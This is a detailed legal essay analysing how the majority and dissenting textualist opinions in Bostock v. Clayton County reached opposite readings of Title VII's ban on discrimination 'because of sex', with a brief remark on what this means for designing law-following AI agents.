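# Disagreement Among Textualists in Bostock v. Clayton County

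## The statute, the three cases and the method all the justices claimed

In *Bostock v. Clayton County*, decided on June 15, 2020, the United States Supreme Court held by six votes to three that an employer who fires someone for being gay or transgender violates Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, a federal law that forbids sex discrimination in employment. One justice wrote for the majority and two wrote dissents. All three claimed to follow textualism, the view that a statute means what its enacted words conveyed to a reasonable reader, not what legislators privately intended. The majority and the dissenters applied it to the same sentence of the statute and reached opposite answers.

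None of the three justices who wrote opinions in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020) thought the question was close. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote for the majority that "[t]he answer is clear". Justice Samuel Alito wrote in dissent that Congress "indisputably did not" outlaw discrimination because of sexual orientation or gender identity in 1964. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, dissenting separately, answered "plainly no" to the question of whether the ordinary meaning of sex discrimination includes discrimination because of sexual orientation.

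The disagreement matters in practice to anyone who builds a law-following agent, an AI system that acts for a user and is designed to refuse or avoid unlawful actions. The case suggests that instructing such an agent to read statutes as textualists do is not enough to settle whether Clayton County could lawfully fire Gerald Bostock.

### The sentence and the three firings

The provision in dispute, 42 U.S.C. 2000e-2(a)(1), appears in *Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964* (1964), published by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the statute. It forbids an employer to turn away a job applicant, to "discharge any individual", or in other ways to "discriminate against any individual" in pay or other terms and conditions of work, "because of such individual's race, color, religion, sex, or national origin". The list does not include sexual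 orientation or gender identity.

Gerald Bostock worked for Clayton County, Georgia, as a child welfare advocate, and under his leadership the county won national awards for its work. After a decade in the job, he began playing in a gay recreational softball league. Influential people in the community allegedly made disparaging comments about his sexual orientation and the league. The county soon fired him, the Supreme Court recounted, for conduct "unbecoming" a county employee. Donald Zarda taught skydiving at Altitude Express, a New York company. After several seasons he mentioned that he was gay, and the company fired him days later.

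Aimee Stephens presented as a man when R. G. & G. R. Harris Funeral Homes, in Garden City, Michigan, hired her. Two years later she began treatment for despair and loneliness. Her clinicians eventually diagnosed gender dysphoria and advised her to start living as a woman. In her sixth year at the company, she wrote to her employer that she would live as a woman full-time after an upcoming vacation. The company fired her before the vacation, telling her "this is not going to work out."

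All three sued under Title VII, and the federal courts of appeals, one level below the Supreme Court, disagreed about whether they had a case. The Eleventh Circuit held that the law does not stop an employer from firing someone for being gay, so Bostock's suit failed as a matter of law. The Second Circuit let Zarda's suit proceed. The Sixth Circuit held that Title VII bars employers from firing people because of their transgender status. The rulings for the employees broke with a long line of earlier ones. By Kavanaugh's count, the first ten courts of appeals to consider sexual orientation had all ruled that Title VII does not cover it, and all 30 or so judges who took part had agreed. The Supreme Court took the cases to settle the conflict. Zarda and Stephens both died during the litigation, and their estates carried it on.

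The employers did not dispute before the Supreme Court that they had fired their employees for being gay or transgender. They argued that Title VII does not prohibit firing someone for that reason. The dispute before the justices was therefore almost entirely about what the statute meant, which is a large part of why the case is so useful to people who study interpretive method. In most litigation, disagreements about method are mixed with disagreements about what happened.

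Chief Justice John Roberts and Justices Ruth Bader Ginsburg, Stephen Breyer, Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan joined Gorsuch's opinion. Justice Clarence Thomas joined Alito's dissent. No other justice joined Kavanaugh's opinion. He analyzed only sexual orientation but added in a footnote that his reasoning would apply in much the same way to gender identity. The Court affirmed the Second and Sixth Circuits, reversed the Eleventh, and sent Bostock's case back for further proceedings.

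### What textualists believe, and why

Most American judges agree that interpreting a statute means carrying out Congress's decisions, but they disagree about how to determine what Congress decided. An intentionalist, in the older sense, looks for what the legislators actually had in mind. A purposivist asks what a reasonable legislator would have been trying to achieve and prefers the reading that advances that aim. A textualist asks what the words would convey to a reasonable reader of English. *Statutory Interpretation* (2023), a Congressional Research Service guide for members of Congress, treats purposivism and textualism as the two leading theories today.

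The guide uses a 2006 case, *Arlington Central School District v. Murphy*, as an illustration. Parents who had won a suit under a federal law on the education of children with disabilities wanted the school district to pay for an expert who had helped them. The law allowed a court to award winning parents "reasonable attorneys' fees as part of the costs". Alito, writing for the majority, held that these words cover lawyers and do not hint at experts, and that neither the law's goals nor its legislative history (the record of Congress's deliberations) could change that. Breyer dissented, arguing that Congress had stated in that record that it meant to include expert fees, and that paying them served the law's basic purpose, a good public education for disabled children. He conceded that his reading was "linguistically the less natural". Fourteen years later, he joined Gorsuch's opinion in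 *Bostock*.

The textualist's main argument is constitutional. A bill becomes law only after both houses of Congress pass its text and present it to the President. Legislators do not vote on the hopes behind the text, and those hopes usually conflict. Rachel Kovner, a federal trial judge who once clerked for Justice Antonin Scalia, explains in a lecture that supporters of a bill may want one thing, while the members whose votes they need insist on limits that serve different ends. For a textualist, the words are the only reliable evidence of the bargain the two sides struck, and a judge who stretches them to serve the law's main purpose risks undoing it. Kovner (2026) notes in *Are We All Textualists Now?* that Scalia's standard example of the opposite approach was *Church of the Holy Trinity v. United States*, an 1892 case in which the Court found that the letter of a statute conflicted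 with its spirit and followed the spirit.

Scalia also worried that a judge looking for an intention nobody had written down would end up finding his own preferences. He thought a judge who keeps to the text has less room to do so, and that citizens can work out what the law is by reading it. He expected this to make the law more certain and predictable.

Critics have answered both arguments. Some of those cited by the Congressional Research Service reply that Congress drafts laws expecting courts to consider their purpose, so a judge who ignores purpose is not being faithful to Congress. Eskridge, Slocum and Tobia (2023), in *Textualism's Defining Moment*, cite studies of leading cases in which Scalia and like-minded judges applied the method far more flexibly than their theory would predict. A case in which textualists disagree, each side certain, counts more against the claim of predictability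 than against the constitutional argument, which would still hold if the right reading of a text were sometimes hard to find.

Textualists read words in context and can consider a law's purpose. Scalia accepted that the evident purpose of a text is part of the context that gives its words meaning. But he wanted judges to gather that purpose from the text, describe it as concretely as possible, and never use it to contradict the text except where the drafters had made an obvious clerical error. John Manning, a Harvard law professor whose work Kovner draws on, says textualists look for evidence of how a reasonable person would use language in the circumstances, while purposivists look for evidence of how a reasonable person would deal with the problem that prompted the law. This distinction is harder to draw in a particular case than in the abstract, because the circumstances in which people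 use language include the problems they are talking about.

Scalia did more than anyone to bring textualism to the Court. For generations before him, according to Eskridge, Slocum and Tobia, judges typically looked for the meaning that legislators had understood, read it in light of the law's public purposes, and applied it reasonably to current circumstances. Scalia looked instead for what an ordinary person would have understood the words to mean when the law was enacted, and he relied on definitions and standard rules of grammar. In 2015 Kagan, who was not a follower of Scalia, said in a public conversation at Harvard that "we're all textualists now". She took it back in a 2022 dissent, writing that the current Court "is textualist only when being so suits it". Kovner argues that today's justices start with the text and in many cases look no further, but that they also reason from purpose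 fairly often, under the names of "context" and "history".

### How much the three opinions have in common

The three justices who wrote opinions in *Bostock* described their task in nearly the same words. Gorsuch wrote that the Supreme Court normally interprets a statute according to "the ordinary public meaning of its terms at the time of its enactment". Alito said that judges must read statutory terms to "mean what they conveyed to reasonable people at the time they were written", a formula he took from a book by Scalia and the legal writer Bryan Garner. Kavanaugh looked for "the ordinary public meaning at the time of enactment". All three sought what the words conveyed to the general public in 1964, although Kavanaugh thought the date mattered little here because the meaning had not changed since.

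They gave the same reason for choosing that target. Gorsuch warned that judges who remodel or update an old statute amend it outside the process that the Constitution reserves to the people's representatives. Alito cited that process by article and section, and accused the majority of usurping it. Kavanaugh wrote that a judge's role is to "follow the law as written". Both dissenters pointed out that Congress had repeatedly considered bills to ban sexual-orientation discrimination at work and had never enacted one. The House passed such a ban in 2007 (235 to 184) and again in 2019 (236 to 173), and the Senate passed one in 2013 (64 to 32), but no bill passed both chambers. Gorsuch argued that the principle that bars judges from adding to a statute also bars them from subtracting from it. Alito quoted the majority's sentences on judicial restraint with approval and objected only that the Court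 had not followed them.

No justice defended an answer because it was good policy. Kavanaugh called the policy arguments for protecting gay employees "very weighty" but said it was for Congress to act on them. Alito distinguished what the law should forbid from what Congress had forbidden in 1964. Gorsuch dismissed the employers' warnings about bathrooms, locker rooms and dress codes, partly as appeals to policy and partly as questions for later cases.

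The justices disagreed about what it means to discriminate against someone "because of" sex, not about the word "sex" itself. The employees had suggested that even in 1964 the word covered more than anatomy and reached some norms about gender identity and sexual orientation, but they conceded the point for the sake of argument. Gorsuch proceeded on the employers' definition, under which "sex" refers only to the biological distinction between male and female. Alito had little ground to object to that definition, given the dictionary entries from the period that he attached to his dissent. Kavanaugh was willing to assume that firing a person for being gay may involve a distinction based on sex "as a very literal matter", but he denied that this settles the ordinary meaning of discriminating "because of" sex.

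Despite this agreement, Alito compared the majority opinion to a pirate ship that "sails under a textualist flag". He said it really rested on a theory Scalia had despised, that courts should update old statutes to fit current values. If he was right, the majority was not textualist, and *Bostock* can teach us little about the method. *Which Textualism?* (Grove 2020) instead treats the majority and the dissents as using competing versions of textualism. That seems the better starting point, if only because Gorsuch's argument depends on dictionaries, grammar and the enacted words.

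The six-to-three vote, however, is a poor guide to how textualists divided. Eskridge, Slocum and Tobia count Gorsuch, Alito, Thomas and Kavanaugh as the Court's devoted textualists. They call the four justices who joined Gorsuch and Roberts pragmatists, and say that in statutory cases the Court's pragmatists typically sign a textualist opinion without comment or write a similar one of their own. Nourse (2019), a law professor at Georgetown, drew a related distinction a year before the decision, between "hard and dramatic" textualists such as Scalia and Gorsuch, who insist that the text can answer every case, and "low-key and pluralistic" ones such as Kagan and Breyer. Roberts, who presents himself as an umpire applying established rules, is harder to place. Neither he nor the four pragmatists wrote an opinion in *Bostock*, so the opinions don't show how far Gorsuch's reasoning, as opposed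 to his result, persuaded them. The dispute among committed textualists is chiefly between Gorsuch and the other three, and by that count the reading that became law was the minority view among them.

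## How the majority derives its rule from the statute's words

In the Supreme Court's majority opinion, Gorsuch defined the key words of Title VII one at a time, combined the definitions into a rule, and only then turned to earlier cases for confirmation. His argument has six steps, which rest on different kinds of support.

1. "Sex" refers only to the biological distinction between male and female. This step rests on the employees' concession.
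2. An employer acts "because of" sex when sex is a but-for cause of the action, meaning a factor without which the action would not have happened. This step rests on precedent, chiefly *Gross v. FBL Financial Services* (2009) and *University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center v. Nassar* (2013).
3. To "discriminate against" people is to treat them worse than others who are similarly situated. Here Gorsuch began with a 1954 dictionary, which defines "discriminate" as making "a difference in treatment or favor (of one as compared with others)". He took the phrase "similarly situated" and the requirement that the difference in treatment be intentional from precedent.
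4. The treatment that counts is the treatment of an individual, not of men or women as groups. This step rests on the wording of the statute, a dictionary definition and precedent.
5. An employer therefore violates Title VII when it intentionally fires an individual employee based in part on sex. This is an inference from the earlier steps.
6. An employer cannot fire someone for being gay or transgender without relying in part on that person's sex. This too is an inference, and Gorsuch supported it mainly with hypothetical cases, such as a man and a woman who are both attracted to men.

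Alito accepted much of this. He agreed that sex need not be the sole or primary cause of a firing, and that Title VII protects individuals rather than groups. "All that is true, but so what?" he wrote. He thought the last step decided the case, and that it was false. Kavanaugh objected to the whole procedure, because a phrase can mean less than its separately defined words add up to. Neither dissenter spent much time on the intermediate steps, although some are less secure than this near-agreement suggests.

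### But-for causation

The test for a but-for cause is to change one thing and see whether the outcome changes. An event can have many such causes. In Gorsuch's example, one driver runs a red light, another fails to signal a turn, and they collide. If the accident would not have happened without both mistakes, each is a but-for cause. An employer therefore cannot avoid liability under Title VII just by naming some other factor that contributed to the firing.

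Gorsuch then imagined an employer that fires women who are Yankees fans but not men who are. A woman fired under this policy would have kept her job if she had been a man or had supported another team. Her sex is one of two but-for causes, which is enough to make the firing "because of sex." An employer that fires a woman for lateness, and would have fired a man who was just as late, has not acted because of sex. Gorsuch treated the firing of a gay employee like the Yankees case. In his view, the two factors are the employee's sex and the sex to which the employee is attracted.

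Congress could have chosen a narrower test. Gorsuch pointed out that other federal statutes use "solely" or "primarily because of", but Title VII does not. With "solely" in the text, the employer in the Yankees example would have a defense, since it keeps women who support other teams. With "primarily", a court would have to decide whether the employee's sex or her baseball loyalties mattered more. Clayton County could then have argued that Bostock's sexual orientation was the main reason for his firing and his sex at most a minor one. Under the but-for test, it doesn't matter which factor weighed more.

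The test's results depend on what else changes along with the factor in question. Suppose a job requires a certain height and an employer turns away a woman who is too short. Had she been born male, she would probably have been taller and might have got the job. Few people would conclude that the employer rejected her because of her sex, since it applied the same height rule to everyone. To avoid concluding that it did, one has to compare her with a man of the same height. Gorsuch's instruction to "change one thing at a time" handles this case, but following it requires knowing which traits count as separate things.

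In *Does Justice Gorsuch's Magnificent Opinion ... Redeem Textualism?*, Cornell law professor Michael Dorf (2020) applied the Yankees example to the justices themselves. He suggested that a conservative justice votes against the conservative establishment's position only when the textual argument is strong and the justice has some sympathy for the result. Each would be a but-for cause of the vote, and neither would be sufficient alone. This is conjecture about motives, and Kavanaugh does not fit it well. Dorf saw no reason to think Kavanaugh less sympathetic to gay rights than Gorsuch, and attributed his vote to his preference for ordinary over literal meaning.

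### Whether "because of" has its everyday sense

Gorsuch set out to find what the statute's words conveyed to the general public in 1964. For "because of", he quoted *Nassar*, in which the Court had written that the phrase's ordinary meaning is "by reason of" or "on account of". He added that "[i]n the language of law" this means but-for causation. He did not cite a dictionary or an example of usage from the period for the phrase.

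The quotation from *Nassar* gives "by reason of" and "on account of" as synonyms for "because of", which any English speaker would accept. These synonyms do not establish Gorsuch's but-for test, because people use them about as selectively as "because of", usually to pick out the reason that matters most. Gorsuch conceded that a fired employee talking to a friend would probably name the primary cause, but he replied that conversational habits do not control the legal test. Shortly before, he had described the cases as a straightforward application of "legal terms with plain and settled meanings", which is rather different from the ordinary public meaning he had promised to find.

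The majority gave "because of" a legal sense, relying on decisions that came 45 and 49 years after the statute. That is not necessarily a mistake, since textualists generally read legal terms of art in their technical sense. *Nassar* describes the but-for test as the traditional one, so a lawyer reading the bill in 1964 might well have understood the phrase this way. Judges also have good reason to follow their court's earlier decisions on the same words. But these arguments rest on legal convention and precedent, so someone who accepts only Gorsuch's stated aim could still ask for evidence that the public in 1964 would have understood "because of" to cover every but-for cause.

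The but-for test helped employers in two earlier cases, *Gross*, which concerned age discrimination, and *Nassar*, which concerned retaliation against employees who complain of discrimination. The employees in those cases wanted a looser standard, under which it would be enough that the forbidden reason played some part in the decision. In *Bostock* the same test helped the employees, because the alternative was a stricter standard based on the main reason that people would give in conversation.

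### Alito's "motivating factor"

In 1991 Congress amended Title VII so that a plaintiff can win by showing that sex was a "motivating factor" in an employer's decision, even if other factors also motivated it. Gorsuch mentioned this "more forgiving" standard but did not rely on it, because he thought the employees won under the but-for test anyway. Alito used it to frame the case, asking whether an employee who proves that sexual orientation was a motivating factor in a firing has proved discrimination because of sex.

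Alito's choice of the 1991 standard would favor the employees if the only question were how much sex must contribute to an employer's decision, because that standard is easier to meet. The law professor Andrew Koppelman, who co-wrote a brief for the employees, drew the opposite conclusion from the same amendment. In *Bostock, LGBT Discrimination, and the Subtractive Moves*, Koppelman (2020) treated the amendment as the statute's own explanation of "because of" and argued that an employer discriminates on the basis of a trait when its decision depends on whether the trait is present. Alito said that the essential question would be the same under any standard of causation and called the majority's long discussion of causation "so much smoke".

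The word "motivating" nevertheless points to a distinction that the word "cause" can hide. The but-for question is what would have happened if a fact had been different, while the question of motive is what the employer was responding to. These usually have the same answer, but an employer could in principle respond only to an employee's orientation, even though the employee's sex was one of the facts that made the orientation what it was. Gorsuch treated the two questions as equivalent when he stated his rule. He first said that an employer is liable if it "intentionally relies in part" on an employee's sex, and then, "put differently", that it is liable if changing the employee's sex would have changed its choice.

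Gorsuch argued that people intend the means they use as well as the ends they seek. Someone who burns down a neighbor's house to improve the view has intentionally committed arson. In the same way, he argued, an employer that wants to be rid of gay employees must treat a man worse for being attracted to men, and so must intentionally rely on his sex. The principle is sound, and it defeats any employer that admits using sex but pleads a further purpose. The employer Alito describes does not admit using sex. It says its rule is about same-sex attraction and applies without regard to whether the employee is a man or a woman. The arson example cannot show that this description is wrong, since nobody doubts that the arsonist meant to set the fire.

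### Individuals and groups

Dictionaries alone did not settle what "discriminate" means. Gorsuch acknowledged that a 1975 dictionary included a sense of discriminating "categorically rather than individually", and that the idea had some intuitive appeal. Under that reading, a court would ask whether a policy leaves women as a whole worse off than men as a whole. He rejected this reading because the sentence in Title VII uses "individual" three times, and his 1954 dictionary defined an individual as "[a] particular being as distinguished from a class, species, or collection". He noted that Congress might have made it unlawful "to prefer one sex to the other", or might have prohibited "sex discrimination", which could have suggested a comparison between the sexes as groups.

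Gorsuch's argument here is the most purely textual part of the majority opinion, and it depends on the words "against any individual" and "such individual's". Kavanaugh left those words out when he shortened the statutory phrase to "discriminate because of sex" and analyzed the ordinary meaning of that. He disclosed the shorthand in a footnote, and a full quotation might not have changed his mind, but the two justices were not always interpreting the same words.

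Gorsuch illustrated the point with a hypothetical employer that fires Hannah for being insufficiently feminine and Bob for being insufficiently masculine. The employer has treated women and men about equally as groups, but it has fired each person in part because of sex. Gorsuch wrote that this doubles the employer's liability instead of removing it. He drew the same conclusion about an employer that fires both Hannah and Bob for being gay.

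The statute's focus on individuals defeats the defense that men and women suffer equally. An employer that harasses one woman cannot excuse itself by promoting other women, and two acts of discrimination do not cancel out. But employers who fire gay men and lesbians alike can make a stronger claim, that no individual has suffered because of sex, since everyone faces the same rule. The word "individual" does not settle that claim, because it identifies the person whose treatment matters but not the people with whom a court should compare that person. On Gorsuch's own definition, discrimination always involves a comparison with others.

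Alito illustrated this difference with *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins*, a 1989 case in which an accounting firm had passed over a woman for partnership. Some comments criticized her as forceful and not feminine enough. Alito accepted that such comments can be evidence of sex discrimination, particularly when the firm would tolerate or even value the same trait in a man. He argued that an expectation that people be attracted to the opposite sex applies equally to men and women and so is not a stereotype about either.

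The example of Hannah and Bob makes that reply harder to defend. Their employer could also claim to apply a single rule, that all employees must conform to the expectations for their sex. Most people would see two rules, one for women and one for men. Alito needs to explain why there is only one rule when the expectation concerns whom an employee is attracted to.

### What the three precedents decided

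After analyzing the text, Gorsuch drew three lessons from three of the Court's earlier Title VII decisions: an employer's label for its practice is irrelevant, sex need not be the sole or primary cause of the employer's action, and treating men and women equally as groups is no defense.

The majority's point about several causes rests mostly on the Supreme Court's decision in *Phillips v. Martin Marietta Corp.* (1971). In 1966 the company told Ida Phillips that it was not accepting applications from women with preschool-age children, although it employed men with children of that age. Yet women made up 70 to 75 percent of applicants for the position, assembly trainee, and 75 to 80 percent of those hired. The lower courts ruled for the company without a trial. The federal government's *Phillips v. Martin Marietta Corporation Brief Amicus Curiae* quotes the appeals court's explanation that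 the company had applied "a two-pronged qualification, i.e., a woman with pre-school age children". The justices rejected that reasoning in a short unsigned opinion, holding that Title VII does not permit one hiring policy for women and another for men when both have young children.

Gorsuch made *Phillips* sound a little more final than it was. In 1971 the Supreme Court sent the case back without holding the company liable. It left open the possibility that the company could justify its policy under an exception for genuine occupational qualifications if it proved that young children affected women's work more than men's. Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote separately to object to that suggestion. The Court's opinion also does not discuss but-for causation. It does establish that adding a second criterion to sex does not take a policy outside the statute, which is what Gorsuch needed.

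*Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978) is the strongest authority for looking at individuals. The department required women to contribute 14.84 percent more to their pensions than comparable men, because women on average live longer and so collect more in payments. The generalization was true, but many of the women would die sooner than the average man, after taking home less pay throughout their careers. The Supreme Court called the statute's focus on the individual "unambiguous" and held the practice unlawful. It also rejected the department's claim that it had relied on longevity and not on sex, because sex was the only factor the department had used to calculate the difference.

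Among the earlier cases, *Manhart* comes closest to Gorsuch's rule. Its test, which the justices borrowed from a 1971 *Harvard Law Review* article, is whether an employer has treated a person "in a manner which but for that person's sex would be different". The Supreme Court also went beyond the text, adding that even if the language were less clear, "the basic policy of the statute" would require fairness to individuals over fairness to classes. In a partial dissent, Chief Justice Warren Burger complained that the majority was reading a revolutionary change for pension plans into the statute without any clear sign that Congress had wanted one. Alito made a similar complaint in 2020.

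In *Oncale v. Sundowner Offshore Services, Inc.* (1998), a man alleged that his male co-workers had singled him out for sexual harassment. The trial court ruled that "Mr. Oncale, a male, has no cause of action" for harassment by other men, and the appeals court agreed. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Gorsuch used the case mainly to show that a statute can reach beyond the main problem its drafters had in mind, but he also read it as an application of the but-for test, because Oncale claimed that he would not have been treated the same way if he had been a woman.

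*Oncale* is harder to reconcile with the idea that groups are irrelevant. The Supreme Court described the critical issue as whether "members of one sex" face disadvantageous conditions that members of the other do not. The better reading is probably that this tests whether an individual suffered because of sex, but an employer that imposes the same disadvantage on gay men and lesbians could cite the wording in its defense.

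Alito answered that *Phillips* and *Manhart* merely prohibited conduct that "plainly constitutes discrimination because of biological sex". He called *Oncale* "thoroughly unremarkable", since anybody reading Title VII would see that it protects men as well as women. He agreed that labels do not matter, and asked whether a bank robber could escape conviction by claiming to be engaged in "asset enhancement". But equally, he argued, an employer's conduct does not become sex discrimination because a court calls it that. He has a point about how far the precedents reach, because in each case the difference between the treatment of men and of women was apparent before anyone applied a test. Martin Marietta had one policy for mothers and another for fathers, the Los Angeles department charged women more than men, and Oncale alleged abuse that a woman would have been spared. The precedents support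 Gorsuch's rule well, but they give much less support to applying it to a policy that employers enforce against both sexes.

### The "canon of donut holes"

The employers also argued that homosexuality and transgender status are concepts distinct from sex, and that Congress would have named them in Title VII if it had wanted to cover them. Gorsuch agreed that the concepts are distinct but rejected the conclusion. He wrote that there is no "canon of donut holes" under which Congress's silence about a specific case creates a tacit exception to a general rule that covers it. Title VII does not mention sexual harassment or discrimination against mothers either, but the Supreme Court had already applied it to both.

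Kavanaugh replied that Congress names sexual orientation when it means to cover it. He wrote that every federal statute that prohibits sexual-orientation discrimination does so expressly and in addition to prohibiting sex discrimination. He invoked the presumption that differences in language convey differences in meaning, quoting a 2018 opinion by Gorsuch. He added that the majority's reading would make the separate references to sexual orientation in those later laws redundant.

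The reply is a weaker argument about Congress's choice of words in 1964 than it first appears. Kavanaugh's examples of enacted laws come from roughly the 25 years before *Bostock*, and a drafter in the 1990s or later who knew that courts had refused to read Title VII to protect gay employees had good reason to name sexual orientation explicitly. Such laws may still be evidence of how people use the words, but that is a different argument. Gorsuch gave little weight to the failed bills to amend Title VII. He suggested that some members of later Congresses may have thought the existing words sufficient, while others may not have considered the question.

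The history of pregnancy under Title VII complicates both sides' arguments. In *General Electric v. Gilbert* (1976), which is not among Gorsuch's three leading precedents, the Court held that an employer could exclude pregnancy from its disability plan without discriminating because of sex. Two years later Congress amended the statute to specify that "because of sex" includes pregnancy. Alito cited the amendment as a sign that the phrase goes no further than conditions biologically tied to one sex. It could equally be a sign that the Court had read general words too narrowly and Congress had to correct it.

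Koppelman thinks the dissenters were subtracting gay and transgender people from a rule whose words include them. Gorsuch assumes the same in his remark about donut holes, which only helps him if the general rule already covers firing someone for being gay. Kavanaugh did not think he was making an exception, because he denied that the rule had ever covered such firings. Gorsuch's principle against implied exceptions cannot settle this disagreement, which depends on whether Clayton County treated Bostock worse than someone similarly situated, and so on who counts as similarly situated.

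## What to hold constant when the employee's sex is changed

Gorsuch's but-for test compares the plaintiff with a real or imagined employee of the other sex, called the comparator, to see whether sex made a difference. Gerald Bostock has two possible comparators, and the result depends on which one the court uses. One is a woman who, like him, is attracted to men, and Clayton County would presumably have kept her. The other is a woman who, like him, is attracted to people of the same sex, and the county would have fired her too if it applied its rule consistently.

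Kavanaugh's dissent treats *Bostock* as a contest between literal and ordinary meaning, with Gorsuch on the literal side. That description doesn't fit Alito's dissent. Before he turned to how people understood the statute in 1964, Alito argued that the majority's textual arguments "fail on their own terms". He denied that an employer who fires people for being gay has to take their sex into account at all.

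### Two employees or four

Gorsuch imagined an employer with two employees, a man and a woman, who are both attracted to men and whom the employer considers "materially identical in all respects" except their sex. If the employer fires the man for being attracted to men but keeps the woman, it has punished him for something it tolerates in her. Pamela Karlan, who argued for Bostock and for Zarda's estate, had built her oral argument on a similar pair. She described two employees who both report that they have just married a partner named Bill, as Dembroff, Kohler-Hausmann and Sugarman recount in *What Taylor Swift and Beyoncé Teach Us About Sex and Causes*.

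Alito replied that this example "loads the dice". An employer who objects to same-sex attraction does not see the two employees as identical apart from sex, because one of them is gay. He wrote that Title VII lists five forbidden grounds and otherwise leaves employers free to decide which differences matter. For example, an employer who thinks Scorpios make bad employees may refuse to hire them. On this view, Gorsuch's two employees differ in both sex and orientation, and an employer who fires only one may have acted on either difference or on both.

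The majority compared a man and a woman who are both attracted to men. To identify the employer's motive, Alito added a woman and a man who are both attracted to women. An employer with a policy against gay employees would fire the man attracted to men and the woman attracted to women. These two differ in sex and in the sex they are attracted to, but both are attracted to their own sex, and Alito inferred that this was the employer's real reason for firing them.

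The employer's rule is to fire anyone attracted to their own sex. The table applies the rule to all four employees, then changes each one's sex in the two ways the justices proposed.

| Employee | Result under the rule | Change sex, keep the sex the employee is attracted to | Change sex, keep the employee's orientation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man attracted to men | Fired | Woman attracted to men: kept | Woman attracted to women: fired |
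| Woman attracted to men | Kept | Man attracted to men: fired | Man attracted to women: kept |
| Woman attracted to women | Fired | Man attracted to women: kept | Man attracted to men: fired |
| Man attracted to women | Kept | Woman attracted to women: fired | Woman attracted to men: kept |

The result changes in every row of the third column, so sex is always a but-for cause there, but it never changes in the fourth, where sex is never a but-for cause. Both columns follow from the same rule, so further evidence about how consistently the employer applied it could not show which column to use.

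Any two of the employee's sex, the sex the employee is attracted to and the employee's orientation determine the third. Gorsuch told courts to "change one thing at a time", and each side can claim to have done so by leaving out one of these three facts. Gorsuch counted only the employee's sex and the sex the employee is attracted to, while Alito counted only the employee's sex and orientation.

Transgender employees present the same problem. Gorsuch compared a transgender woman with a woman identified as female at birth, so he changed the sex identified at birth and held gender identity constant. An employer that wanted to hold transgender status constant would compare the transgender woman with a transgender man, whom it would also have fired.

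Kavanaugh also used an example with four employees: a straight man, a straight woman, a gay man and a lesbian. Their employer must let two of them go for financial reasons. An employer hostile to women fires the two women, and an employer hostile to gay people fires the gay man and the lesbian. Kavanaugh concluded that these are distinct biases with distinct victims, and that treating one as a form of the other misunderstands "common language, human psychology, and real life". The example shows that the biases are distinct, which Gorsuch had conceded, but not that the second employer can act on its preference without relying on anyone's sex. An employer who dislikes women and one who dislikes employees of either sex who depart from traditional sex roles would also fire different people, and both could violate Title VII.

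### The holiday party

In another of Gorsuch's examples, an employer has a policy of firing any employee it knows to be gay. At an office party, a model employee introduces a manager to Susan, the employee's wife. Gorsuch wrote that whether the employer will fire this employee "depends entirely" on whether the employee is a man or a woman.

Alito thought the example disproved the majority's argument. The employer presumably knew before the party that this employee was a woman and still rated her a model employee. At the party it learned her sexual orientation and fired her because of this new information.

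The order in which an employer learns facts about an employee cannot determine whether it discriminated because of sex. Suppose Martin Marietta, the company in *Phillips* that turned away mothers of young children, had hired Ida Phillips, thought highly of her work, and fired her on discovering that she had a small child. The company would have learned something new about her child, not her sex, but it would still have treated her worse than a father.

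Gorsuch's example also proves less than he thought. It fixes Susan's sex and leaves the employee's open, so the decision can depend only on the employee's sex. If the manager instead knew that the employee was a woman but had yet to meet her spouse, the decision would depend entirely on the spouse's sex.

### The application form

Alito's best example is an employer who announces that it does not hire gay, lesbian or transgender people and carries out the policy with a form, without learning the applicant's sex. When Congress enacted Title VII, the United States military refused to enlist gay men and lesbians, and for years afterward it required applicants to state on a form whether they were "homosexual". Alito argued that nobody can intentionally discriminate because of a characteristic they do not know about. If the policy is lawful when the employer does not know an applicant's sex, he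 added, it does not become unlawful when the employer does. An employer who fires a thief does not discriminate because of sex merely by knowing the thief's sex.

At oral argument Karlan had conceded that a case of this kind might be the rare one in which discrimination because of sexual orientation is not a subset of sex discrimination. Gorsuch rejected the concession and imagined an application form with a single box for applicants who are either black or Catholic. He reasoned that an employer that rejects everyone who ticks the box violates Title VII, even if it never learns which description fits a particular applicant. He also argued that no one could write instructions for the "homosexual" box, for an applicant who does not know the word, without using "man", "woman", "sex" or a synonym.

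Neither reply quite meets Alito's point. Anyone who ticks the black-or-Catholic box has at least one protected trait that the employer penalizes, whereas someone who ticks the homosexual-or-transgender box could be a man or a woman, and the employer is willing to hire both. As for the instructions, Alito answered that applicants may need to know their own sex to fill in the form, but the employer does not need to know it to reject them. He also objected to the broader idea that Title VII covers discrimination on any ground "inextricably bound up with sex", in Gorsuch's phrase. Alito wrote that the statute prohibits discrimination because of sex itself, not because of everything defined with reference to sex. For example, an employer may surely turn away an applicant with a record of sexual harassment, even though sexual harassment is defined with reference to sex.

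Gorsuch's argument would have been stronger if the box on the application form were for applicants whose spouse is of another race. An employer who rejected everyone who ticked it would not learn any applicant's race and would still be willing to hire people of every race. Few lawyers would call that policy lawful under Title VII, so not knowing an individual's trait cannot be a complete defense. But the example works only if discrimination against people in interracial relationships is race discrimination, which needs its own explanation.

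### Other employers with rules of the same shape

The employers in *Bostock* urged the Supreme Court to hold sexual orientation constant. Gorsuch addressed their argument only after he had applied the test with his own comparator, and he treated it as a repetition of two earlier mistakes, asking either for equal treatment of men and women as groups or for proof that sex was the sole or primary cause. His remark that an employer who fires both lesbians and gay men doubles its liability assumes that each firing was unlawful, which the choice of comparator has to determine.

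Gorsuch made a better argument using a hypothetical employer who wants to restore the gender roles of the 1950s and hires only men as mechanics and only women as secretaries. The employer turns down a qualified woman who applies to be a mechanic. Comparing her with a man who applied for the same job plainly shows that she lost it because of her sex. The employer objects that this comparison changes both her sex and her failure to conform to 1950s gender roles. To hold the nonconformity constant, it argues, she should be compared with a man who applied to be a secretary, whom it would also have turned down.

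The same table describes this example if "the job applied for" replaces "the sex the employee is attracted to" and "nonconformity" replaces "orientation". Gorsuch observed that nobody would accept the employer's defense, which is enough to show that an employer cannot escape Title VII just by finding a description under which it treats both sexes alike. The example also counts against Alito's claim that employers may decide for themselves whether two employees are materially identical, because this employer sincerely regards nonconformity as material.

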